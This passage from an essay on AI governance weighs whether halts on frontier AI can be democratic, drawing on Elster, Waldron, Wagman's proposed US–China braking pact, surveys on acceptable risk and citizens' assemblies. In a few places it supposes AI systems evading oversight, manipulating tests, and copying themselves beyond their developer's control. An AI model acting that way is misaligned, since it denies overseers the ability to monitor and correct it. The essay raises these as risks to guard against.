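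Fixing a rule early does not make it impartial, though. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who approved of laws so firm that even a king could not repeal them and cited the Persians in the Book of Daniel. The story is an odd choice, because the law in it was public and applied to everyone but was aimed at one man. Officials who wanted to be rid of Daniel, and knew that he prayed every day, persuaded the king to forbid prayer to anyone but himself for thirty days. The king regretted the law once they caught Daniel, but he could not repeal it, so Daniel was thrown to the lions.

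Legislators writing an AI halt would know nearly as much. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each can work out how a given formula would affect it. A rule that takes effect in three years is fairer than one that takes effect next month, because the companies' ranking may have changed by then. But people who fear an intelligence explosion do not think a halt can wait three years, so for AI the fairness argument is the weakest of the four.

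### Negotiating when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, has extended the defense of rules agreed in advance to rival states. She had already drawn on that experience to write about AI governance in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, published in May 2026. Her September article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, assumes that neither country will slow down if the other might be secretly racing ahead. Nor will they soon agree on privacy, censorship or military uses. But neither gains from losing control of AI that can copy itself, evade oversight or help somebody cause a biological catastrophe. Wagman therefore advises them to negotiate when to brake and leave aside how fast AI should move.

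They would agree in advance on early warning signs. Wagman suggests a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual growth in the use of computing power, and development practices that make it much harder for people to see what the systems are doing. If these signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous capability too fast for safeguards to keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause before AI reached it.

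This is close to what Ulysses did, since each government expects to want to race when the moment comes and binds itself in advance. Unlike an individual, a nation has nobody outside it to hold it to its commitment, and a treaty helps by having each rival hold the other to the agreement. Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance becomes the sensible strategy.

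The proposal is not yet a formula, because its indicators have no numbers attached. Even with numbers, officials in Washington and Beijing would have to judge what counts as "faster than safeguards can keep up," and their judgments would have to be compatible. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, and China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

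The agreement would not be democratic just because two governments made it in advance. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), Pettit observes that few people would call a regime democratic, however fair its elections, if it lacked some means of contestation such as a viable opposition or independent courts. Chinese citizens would have neither to help them challenge a badly chosen indicator. Americans would have both, but these could achieve little if every change required Beijing's consent. Negotiators might also want to keep the exact limits secret so that developers could not stay just below them, and then the public would have no specific number to challenge.

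A looser arrangement would leave more choices open. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for "building the brakes", which means giving societies the option to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Somebody would still have to decide to use that option, under the pressure that worries Elster and Pettit, but nobody would be bound by a formula that turned out to be wrong. Carlsmith also separates "red-lighting", or stopping progress, from "green-lighting", or approving more of it once it is safe enough, and expects green-lighting to be hard to organize between countries because joint evaluations might expose secret algorithms. Any pact on when to halt development has this problem. If the parties have not agreed on how to end a temporary halt, it may last until one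 of them withdraws.

### Waldron's objection

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the story of Ulysses does not fit politics. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will take away his reason, so he can trust his earlier self over his later one. A legislature usually wants to change an old rule because it has a new majority with different views, not because it has lost its reason. As Kis explains Waldron's account, there is no ground for treating the earlier majority's opinion as the community's real one, so precommitment means that one majority binds a later one.

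Waldron was writing about constitutional rights that judges enforce, but the objection may be even stronger for AI. A later Congress would probably know more about AI than the Congress that wrote the rule, which is a reason to trust its decision. But it would also be under more pressure, which is a reason to trust the earlier one. If a majority in 2029 wanted to cut a 90-day wait to 30 days, its members would most likely have seen three years of harmless models and also faced three years of lobbying.

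A rule is not democratic just because people voted for it. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, reports Waldron's point that a people could adopt an undemocratic policy without making it democratic. A vote to abolish elections would be an example. González-Ricoy defends precommitment by asking which conditions a constitutional right must meet to count as democratic. The same question needs to be asked of AI rules.

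David Estlund, discussing Waldron's book *Law and Disagreement*, questions how much disagreement deserves this kind of respect. People disagree about nearly everything, but some objections are crazy or vicious, and Waldron's argument needs disagreements that are reasonable. Many disagreements about AI are reasonable. Informed people give very different odds of a catastrophe, and somebody with a fatal illness may reasonably accept more risk for faster medical research than a healthy person would. Defenders of a halt therefore cannot assume that everybody who would loosen it has impaired judgment.

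Kis offers them a better reply. He accepts that later majorities are sane, but argues that people can still have reason to commit themselves to whichever procedure is more likely to produce correct decisions. They can judge which procedure that is without agreeing on the decisions themselves. His example is representative government, where an ordinary voter has little reason to study a complicated issue because one vote almost never changes the result, while representatives have time, paid advisers and a real chance of changing it. Similarly, someone might prefer a rule set in advance to approvals that a regulator makes in a few weeks using information that mostly comes from the company. This reasoning supports a halt that gives the legislature time to study a model much more than it supports one that overrides whatever the legislature then concludes.

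Another of Waldron's objections helps the defenders of formulas. Ulysses gave his crew exact instructions, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles, so a people that binds itself to a bill of rights hands real decisions to the judges. Auditors who count days are much more like the crew. A formula keeps the decision with the people who wrote it because it is mechanical, which is the quality its critics dislike. By the same reasoning, every phrase like "significantly greater capabilities" leaves some of the decision to whoever interprets it.

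Waldron also holds that passing panics do not justify entrenched constraints, because a delay can deal with them and leave majority rule intact. An AI halt could itself be such a delay. Suppose crossing a limit stops a company for 90 days, and Congress can lift the halt by a simple majority after the first 30. A future majority could still get its way after a month. Congress could also repeal the whole rule on the first day, but it would have to do so openly. Because this rule would bind companies tightly while barely constraining Congress, it is probably the form of halt least vulnerable to Waldron's objection. But it would offer little protection if the temptation to lift the halt lasted more than a month, as it surely would if it came from competition with China.

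Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, replies more generally that Waldron underestimates how complex the institutions of self-government are. A legislature's current majority is only one of them. In the United States, even an ordinary law has some protection from a new majority, because a president can veto its repeal. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president and 34 senators could keep a halt rule in force. People who object to binding future majorities would also have to object to much ordinary American lawmaking, as some of them do.

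### Elster's change of mind

In 1979 Elster suggested that societies could bind themselves as individuals do, for instance through independent central banks or periodic elections. He later withdrew most of this. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits his change of mind to a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that nobody in politics ever tries to bind himself, "only to bind others". Elster considers the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view.

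*Ulises revisitado*, a longer piece of self-criticism by Elster, illustrates Seip's point with the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometers of the legislature without its permission. The king had no say in the matter. Elster then imagines a constitutional assembly in which 51% favor strong property rights but expect to become a minority soon. They use their 51% to require a 67% majority for any change, so that 34% of the votes are enough to keep the rule in place. In both cases one group binds another, and the same thing could happen with an AI halt. A majority about to lose power could entrench a very generous limit as easily as a strict one, and its successors would then be unable to tighten it.

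Elster adds that binding people too tightly can backfire. He quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought the French should be treated like lunatics whom one doesn't tie up for fear of enraging them. An AI industry and a government that both hated a rule they could not amend might ignore it.

Defenders can concede most of this, because a halt rule mainly binds others. It binds AI companies as ordinary laws do, and an ordinary law such as a speed limit can be justified without a theory of precommitment. The theory has to justify only the part of the rule that restrains the government itself, by denying a president or regulator the power to approve a model that the rule would halt. Elster grants that such restraint happens. Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90 created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws, and the Czech parliament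 of 1992 barred the government from running the central bank, even though governments are formed from parliamentary majorities.

He also allows that a constraint may do good whatever the motives behind it. That is true, but it doesn't show that a halt is a democratic choice. If a company lobbied for a waiting period to hold back its rivals and the wait happened to prevent a disaster, the public would have benefited by luck.

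### What makes a rule a democratic choice

The defense works for some halt rules and fails for others, depending on four conditions.

One condition is that someone the public has empowered, and can remove, must choose the number, unless voters choose it themselves, as the Swiss did when they approved their debt brake in 2001. Forecasters, chief executives or a citizens' assembly can propose a number, but the proposal becomes a democratic choice only when a body with public authority adopts it.

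That body must have had real alternatives to choose from. If legislators can only accept or reject 90 days, whoever drafted the bill has made most of the choice. Legislators should be able to vote for a much longer wait or for none, and they need to know roughly how much delay and risk each option would involve.

The number also has to be public, along with the definitions that affect the result. People learn little from a published cap of 15% if nobody outside the agency knows whether idle chips count.

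The last condition, a workable route to revision, is the hardest to design, because a rule that is easy to change gives little protection against pressure. Elster's survey of constitutions describes a range of amendment procedures. In Norway, one parliament has to propose an amendment and a later one has to adopt it. That would be too slow for an AI rule, which might be obsolete before the second vote. Bulgaria's assembly can amend the constitution with a three-quarters majority in three votes on three different days. A proposal that wins more than two-thirds but less than three-quarters can return after two to five months and pass with two-thirds. Those majorities would be too high for a halt rule, by Waldron's reasoning, but holding several votes on different days is a sensible protection against panic, and a legislature could combine it with a simple majority.

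Suppose Congress passes a law with a 90-day wait. Before the final vote, it considers amendments for no wait, 30 days and nine months, and it records how every member voted. The law states the figure at the top and defines a significantly more capable model as one that gains a set number of points on a named index. It expires after two years unless Congress renews it. This rule meets the four conditions, and a voter who dislikes it knows which members to blame. It could still be a bad rule, since Congress may have been frightened or misinformed. The index is another weakness. If an unelected private organization owns it and can change its tests, that organization can change which models have to wait.

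Now suppose that Congress only instructs an agency to halt models that pose "unacceptable risk", and a panel of experts writes the limit into an annex. Congress's delegation gives the panel some authority, but Congress never chose how much risk to accept. The experts may have privately considered several limits. They publish the one they chose, a score of 0.62 on a combined scale, and put the scale's weights in a separate document. The agency can revise the annex within a month, much faster than Congress could amend a law. But only the panel can propose a revision, so an outsider who thinks 0.62 is too high can only write a letter asking for one.

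Congress could fix this without abolishing the panel by treating it more like one of Pettit's electoral commissions. The panel would present three possible limits and estimate the risk and delay under each. Congress would pick one, the panel would apply it, and anyone with a serious objection could force a public review. The annex would then be about as democratic as the 90-day law, and much more democratic than a law Congress passed hours after a lobbyist supplied the number in it.

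## Who should choose the acceptable risk: governments, expert panels or citizens

Congress is an obvious body to pick one of the panel's three limits because voters can remove its members. But it answers only to Americans, and an American model that caused a global catastrophe would kill people in other countries too. Some people think the question of who chooses matters more than the choice between rules and discretion. In their view, a halt formula is legitimate only if the right people choose its risk tolerance, the level of risk they accept on everybody's behalf.

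Choosing a risk tolerance is a different job from estimating a risk. A panel that puts the chance of a catastrophe from a new model at 2% has not shown that 2% is a fair price for, say, curing Alzheimer's disease five years sooner. (In practice values affect the estimate as well, so the two jobs are harder to separate than this suggests.)

At present, the acceptable risk is mostly chosen by people who work for AI companies. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in the autumn of 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) replied that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Austin's further claim, that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade, is harder to support. Austin cites polling in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and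 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction while safeguards are put in place. But people can want regulation and a pause and still accept some bad things from AI, as they do from cars.

### Companies as judges of their own risk

When Dario Amodei first called for a slowdown in September 2026, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with employee-like access. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that the plan leaves the industry to police itself. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf expects it to revise any commitment that gets in its way.

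Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of that salary, will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, Karpf expects the money to come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

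This prediction rests on an analogy, which is a stronger argument against voluntary evaluators than against those a regulator hires and pays. Amodei's November principles for legislation also address part of the complaint, because a law would bind companies in a way their own pledges do not.

Even a company full of honest people could have an incentive to accept too much risk. Suppose a model would earn its maker $10 billion but might cause $5 trillion of damage. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so considering only its own finances, it breaks even when the chance of disaster is 1% (10/1,000). If nobody else gained from the model, society would break even at 0.2% (10/5,000). Karpf would like the Federal Trade Commission to hold companies liable for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it has. The company's limit isn't always too high, though.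 If customers gained another $40 billion from this model, society would also break even at 1% (50/5,000), but only by coincidence.

### What experts think about who should decide

AI experts mostly share the distrust of company control. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a joint project of researchers at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the experts invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. About 70% of the invitations went to the OECD's network of experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and the rest to established AI researchers.

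| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should provide input | 1.43 |
| The public should provide input | 0.66 |

The experts objected much more to companies choosing the acceptable risk than to governments doing so, and they preferred panels to both. They wanted the most input from academics, who made up about a quarter of the respondents, and the least from the public. Of nine ways to justify a threshold, they gave the least support to basing it on people's preferences, ranking this below expert opinion and comparison with other industries. Some respondents may have doubted that anyone could measure those preferences,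 but experts also have a stake in how much say experts get.

The ratings are also weak evidence on halts. The statements that divided respondents most included one on whether a capability threshold should decide if development pauses. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. About two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada.

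If a panel of stakeholders chooses the acceptable risk, someone must also decide who sits on it. For example, a nine-member panel might set the limit at its members' median preference. If three members from industry would accept a 5% risk, three officials 1%, and three people from civil society 0.1%, the limit is 1%. If industry takes two of civil society's seats, the limit rises to 5%, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new about AI.

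The makeup of the panel would also affect its estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Amodei. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything, so most gave less. Whoever selects the experts therefore has a good deal of influence over whether a risk-based halt is triggered.

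The case for letting elected governments choose the acceptable risk is that voters can punish them for a choice they dislike. This can work for AI, since Democrats attacked the Trump administration's resistance to AI regulation during the 2026 midterm campaign, according to a Washington Post report that Hendrix cites. But elections are a poor way to find out how much risk voters will accept. Voters choose a candidate for many reasons, and a candidate who promises to "slow AI down" has not told them whether to expect a limit of 1% or 0.01%.

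### What risk people say they would accept

Asking people directly what risk they would accept should help, but most pollsters have asked how fast AI development should go. In September 2026, 77% of American adults told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should stop or slow down, while 55% said so to CBS News and YouGov about a week earlier. According to the wording Hendrix reprints, both of Quinnipiac's cautious options ended "until their safety can be evaluated", while the CBS and YouGov options had no such condition. That phrase may well explain part of the gap, since a delay is easier to support when it has a purpose and an end.

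A legislature can't derive a numerical risk limit from any of this. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a two-week wait or a permanent ban. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But people who are worried may still accept a small chance of disaster for a large benefit, and some people may be calm only because they think there is no such chance.

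*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of 933 Australians surveyed wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In the same survey, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (UQ, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026), so people answered before the following summer's AI incidents and arguments about pacing.

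At least one proposal from 2026 would allow far more risk than this. Under the AI Futures Project's example of a limit, a single company could reach in one month the 1% risk that half of these Australians refused. The comparison is rough, partly because a catastrophe need not be existential. The Australians were also weighing risk against benefits, while the AI Futures Project was looking for a limit that governments might adopt during a race. An Australian who refused the 1% risk might accept it if the alternative were a 5% risk from a less careful company abroad.

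The same survey shows how much the choice of unit matters when setting an acceptable risk. Noetel reports that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. A person who took ten flights a year for 75 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025%. The forecasters Noetel cites put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%, so on this comparison AI falls far short. But if a regulator applied the aviation figure to each chatbot conversation, and people had a billion conversations a day, the rule would tolerate about 33 deaths a day, which very few of the 94% can have intended.

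People also find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. A pollster could check for this by asking half the sample about a 1% risk and the other half about a 0.1% risk. If the same share of each half refused the risk, the answers would be useful evidence of a strong dislike of catastrophe, but no one could use them to set a limit.

Even a perfectly accurate poll would not settle what risk is acceptable. If half the public accepts a 1% risk and half refuses it, a 1% limit imposes the risk on everyone who refused. Nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe the way a nervous passenger can stay off a plane. Deciding whether a bare majority is enough to impose that risk requires debate among the people affected, which a poll doesn't provide.

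### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

The argument for letting citizens choose rests on citizens' assemblies. Organizers select members by lot so that they roughly resemble the population, and the members hear from experts and debate before reaching a conclusion. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, have argued for using these assemblies on AI questions since at least 2023, when they and Andrew Sorota published *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

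Landemore and Tang proposed an assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026) that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They see two races, one between American companies and one between Washington and Beijing, and compare each to a "stag hunt". In this parable from Rousseau, hunters will catch a stag and eat for days if they all stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take the hare.

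To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of five companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth 0. A company should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all four rivals will too is above 75%. If each rival is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so the company races. If each is 95% likely, the chance rises to about 81% and the company slows down. A little more trust changes the outcome, which is why Landemore and Tang want a way for rivals to reassure each other and see no need for a world authority that could force them to slow down.

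In their view, this takes verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. If companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, the evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An independent assembly might reassure rivals by taking the choice of threshold away from the companies, though it would still need the evaluators to inspect data centers.

All of this assumes that the players prefer the stag to winning the race alone. If winning alone were worth 5, a company would race even if it were certain that everyone else would hold back. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness can solve it by reassuring the players. Hendrix quotes President Trump explaining his opposition to a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he would rather win than share the benefits of holding back.

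### What an assembly should leave to experts

Governing AI involves several jobs, and the case for using an assembly is good for only some of them. Critics often object that a nurse or a bus driver cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, but assembly members don't have to make that judgment.

An assembly is well suited to setting values because its members can discuss what society wants from AI and how much risk it should bear, and these decisions are not urgent. Diagnosing a technical incident requires specialist knowledge and speed, so an assembly is a poor choice for that task. Telling a few hundred people how a model escaped its controls might also help someone repeat the escape.

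Emergency decisions need both legitimacy and speed. An assembly can decide in advance how far officials may go, so that officials can act quickly within those limits. Later, the assembly can review whether they stayed within them.

Suppose the assembly decides in March that officials may shut down a model everywhere for up to 14 days if it copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, as long as they publish their reasons within three days. In June a model seems to do this. Engineers work out what happened, and officials shut the model down the same evening. In the autumn the assembly asks why the shutdown lasted 19 days, five more than it had allowed. In this arrangement, the assembly decides how much disruption is acceptable and leaves the technical investigation to engineers.

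This division of labor would still leave problems. The March assembly might not have foreseen what happened in June, and officials would then have to exceed its bounds or do nothing. An assembly that reviews how officials applied its own rules may also be slow to admit that the rules were bad.

The usual precedent is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–20, whose 150 members drew up detailed proposals for meeting a national emissions target and considered who would bear the costs. The government had already set that target, a cut of at least 40% by 2030. An AI assembly would instead have to choose the target and leave most of the means to specialists. The convention shows that randomly chosen people can master a complicated subject, but it is weaker evidence that they can agree on an acceptable chance of disaster.

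Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council that would ask less of its members. One hundred Americans would spend three months learning about AI before starting two-year terms. They would then select three "constitutions", or sets of principles for AI systems, from drafts by AI companies and others, rather than write their own. The same arrangement could work for halt rules, because people can compare a strict limit with a loose one more easily than they can devise their own. But experts from government and industry would compile the council's training materials, which would let the companies influence how members understood the risks before they saw any drafts.

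### Whether the public can keep up

An assembly may take a year or more, and AI companies release several new models in that time. Landemore therefore suggests a three-tier consultation in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026).

In the first tier, chatbots from the leading companies would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI that shows where regions disagree. In the second tier, people would debate each other online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third would add local and national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a final global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. If time ran out, the world would still have the first draft.

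The technology for the first two tiers largely exists. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in a single week. In 2022 Meta ran online deliberations with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, though the topic was harassment in virtual reality.

Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and that the models tend to express more extreme values than the average person and to flatten moral differences when they summarize. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of abandoned positions, though a few companies would still control all the models. She also points out that the men who wrote most early democratic constitutions left women out, and that later generations corrected this. Those corrections took more than a century in some countries. There might not be as much time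 to correct a chatbot consultation that missed the people who refuse to use AI, who may well be among the most cautious.

Karpf's objection also applies here, since the companies would run a consultation about how they should be governed. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't end up owning the process, but they would still have supplied the first draft.

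The draft would also probably not contain a risk limit. Asking "What should AI never do?" is useful for writing a constitution but doesn't produce the number a formula needs, because people can agree that AI should never cause a pandemic without agreeing on whether a 0.1% chance of one is acceptable. For a halt rule, the organizers would need to ask about tradeoffs, as the Australian survey did, and let people hear replies before they answered.

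A cheaper way to save time is to use assemblies that already meet. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes the option of an expert group with money to commission work from existing bodies. Such a group might ask a standing assembly on climate to consider AI's effects on the environment. The formula also relieves some of the time pressure, because an assembly can choose a limit once a year and auditors can apply it to each model in between. Critics of formulas rarely acknowledge this advantage, but an assembly would find it much harder to take part if officials judged every model separately.

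### Weak mandates

Governments can ignore a citizens' assembly, and they often do. President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter", but his government then rejected or weakened many of them. Assembly members have no votes in parliament to bargain with, and voters can't remove them. Ireland dealt with this by adding a referendum. Its assembly of 2016–18 recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018.

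No mechanism exists for a global referendum on AI. Landemore expects that a global AI constitution, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, would have no court to enforce it and would bind governments only through the risk to their reputations. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. That might persuade a mid-sized country, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the best AI chips. A declaration's influence also builds up over decades, which is too slow to be much use to people who expect the danger within a few years.

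Other critics doubt that assemblies deserve so much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy, including Landemore's, for concentrating on random selection and deliberation. It favors studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. This matters for halts because an assembly disbands when it has finished its work. If officials have stopped applying its limit three years later, someone else has to notice, probably a newspaper, a union or a political party.

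A national legislature could give a citizens' assembly more weight without giving up its own authority. Congress, for example, could promise to hold a recorded vote on the assembly's limit within 60 days and allow no amendments before that vote. Members could still reject the limit, but their names would be on record, and an opponent at the next election could ask why they had accepted, say, ten times the risk that 150 ordinary Americans recommended after months of study.

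### Whose public counts

Even a well-designed American citizens' assembly would exclude people in other countries who share the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* holds that halting the race requires coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". For a halt, the relevant parties are mainly those able to develop frontier AI. Nigeria has no frontier AI company to restrain, so negotiators could leave it out, although a global catastrophe would kill Nigerians as surely as Americans. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by contrast, warns that governance will lack legitimacy unless affected people across the world can help shape it.

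The philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle behind that warning in a 2007 article on "enfranchising all affected interests". Giving everyone a decision affects a say in it seems fair but is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. Goodin argued that escaping the circle requires including everybody whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

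Giving foreigners a vote is much less absurd for a risk of human extinction than for a bus service, because extinction would take exactly as much from a foreigner as from a citizen. Goodin also considered second-best remedies for outsiders without a vote, such as limiting what a state may do to them or making it pay compensation. Compensation is worthless after extinction, so if outsiders cannot vote on the risk, their remaining protection is a strict limit on how much of it others may impose.

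The principle that everyone at risk counts equally is hard to put into practice. A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include roughly 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. US senators would probably not accept an AI limit from a body that was 4% American, and they would ask whether its Chinese members had felt free to speak. Reserving more seats for Americans would please the Senate, but people at risk would no longer count equally.

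The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that any international body could be democratic. In a 1999 essay, he described such bodies as systems of bargaining among officials. Citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in long-established democracies, and at the international level they have no shared parties, elections or public debate to help them do so. The larger the body, the less influence any one person can have. Dahl wanted people to count the loss of democratic control as a disadvantage of international organizations and to stop calling them democratic, but he did not want countries to abandon them.

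Dahl was more favorable to random selection. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand citizens who would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. But he meant it to supplement elected government, and most of his objections to international bodies would apply to a global version. Unlike a national minipopulus, a global one would have no voter-controlled parliament to advise.

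In 2009, Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik replied to skeptics like Dahl. They argued that democracy requires not only participation but also protection against powerful factions, respect for minority rights and well-informed debate, and that an international body can improve all of these within its member states. For instance, an AI company that is well connected in Washington would find it harder to win a quiet exemption from a limit that five other governments were watching. Legislators would also have assessments that didn't come from the company.

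They accepted that an international body can weaken participation, and judged such bodies case by case. Their argument seems right for a pact among democracies. It applies less well to China, which has no free elections or opposition for a treaty to strengthen. And because it concerns democracy within member states, it doesn't cover Nigerians if Nigeria is not a member. A strict limit would make them safer, but they would have had no part in choosing it.

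### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

A treaty that sets a numerical limit needs a way to update it, and ratifying a new treaty can take years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure for this called adjustment. A proposal to change the limits on a listed chemical goes to all the parties at least six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The new limit doesn't have to be ratified by national parliaments. It binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

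Governments used this to move quickly. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, a group of chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by about the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

The shortcut applies only to chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties agreed to add HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, in 2016, but the US Senate didn't approve the amendment until 2022. An AI treaty on this model could lengthen a waiting period or lower a compute threshold within about a year, but replacing compute with a capability score would require ratification. The limit could therefore keep up with AI only while compute remained a useful metric.

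Legislatures had agreed to this in advance. In 1990 Congress instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American schedule whenever the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened theirs, and a later Congress could have repealed the instruction. This answers Dahl fairly well, since American voters could still hold their representatives responsible. But ozone was an easier problem for governments than AI is. Countries could measure how many tonnes of a chemical they produced, and industry developed substitutes for CFCs, whereas nobody can offer an AI company a harmless substitute for a more capable model.

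The protocol's double majority may be the most useful part to copy, because it gives weight to countries that produce little of the danger. An AI treaty could require one majority from the states with frontier companies and another from the states without them, so that Nigeria and Brazil could help block a looser limit but not impose a stricter one by themselves. If the first group contained only the United States and China, either could veto any change, because a majority would require both.

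## How the metric and the risk limit decide whether a halt happens

Any body with the authority to limit AI risk, whether Congress, a citizens' assembly or the parties to a treaty, still has to define exactly what it is limiting. People argue mostly about the size of the limit, but the definitions can matter just as much to whether a company has to stop.

### Which harms, over what period, and where

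Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed risk limits in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, shipping and spaceflight. They found that a regulator has to decide which harms count, over what period and in what territory, before it can choose an acceptable level of risk.

American rocket launches show that how a regulator groups harms can matter. The regulator used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a launch, which are explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, it replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for the combined risk. Koessler and colleagues note that the total stayed about the same, since the old limits added up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million.

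But some launches that would have failed before can now pass. For example, a rocket with a debris risk of 60 in a million and risks of 10 in a million each from toxic release and blast breaks the old debris limit, but its total of 80 is within the new limit. No launch that met all three old limits can fail the new one, because its total was at most 90, so the change could only help launch companies, even though it looks like a simplification of the rules.

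An AI law could make the same change by replacing separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control with one combined limit. A company with excellent biosecurity and a poorly controlled model would have to stop under the separate limits, but under the combined limit its biosecurity could make up for the poor control. Someone who fears loss of control much more than the other two risks would have good reason to oppose combining the limits.

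The period over which risk is counted also matters. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months might suit the business calendar, but point out that a biological weapon can take several years to develop. If a model helped a group start on a weapon in 2027 and the group released it in 2030, the deaths would fall outside a 12-month limit.

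US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the wider population within 50 miles. AI companies have customers nearly everywhere, so Koessler and colleagues think a limit on AI risk may have to cover the whole world. A law that counted only American deaths would allow a model whose main danger was to hospitals in India.

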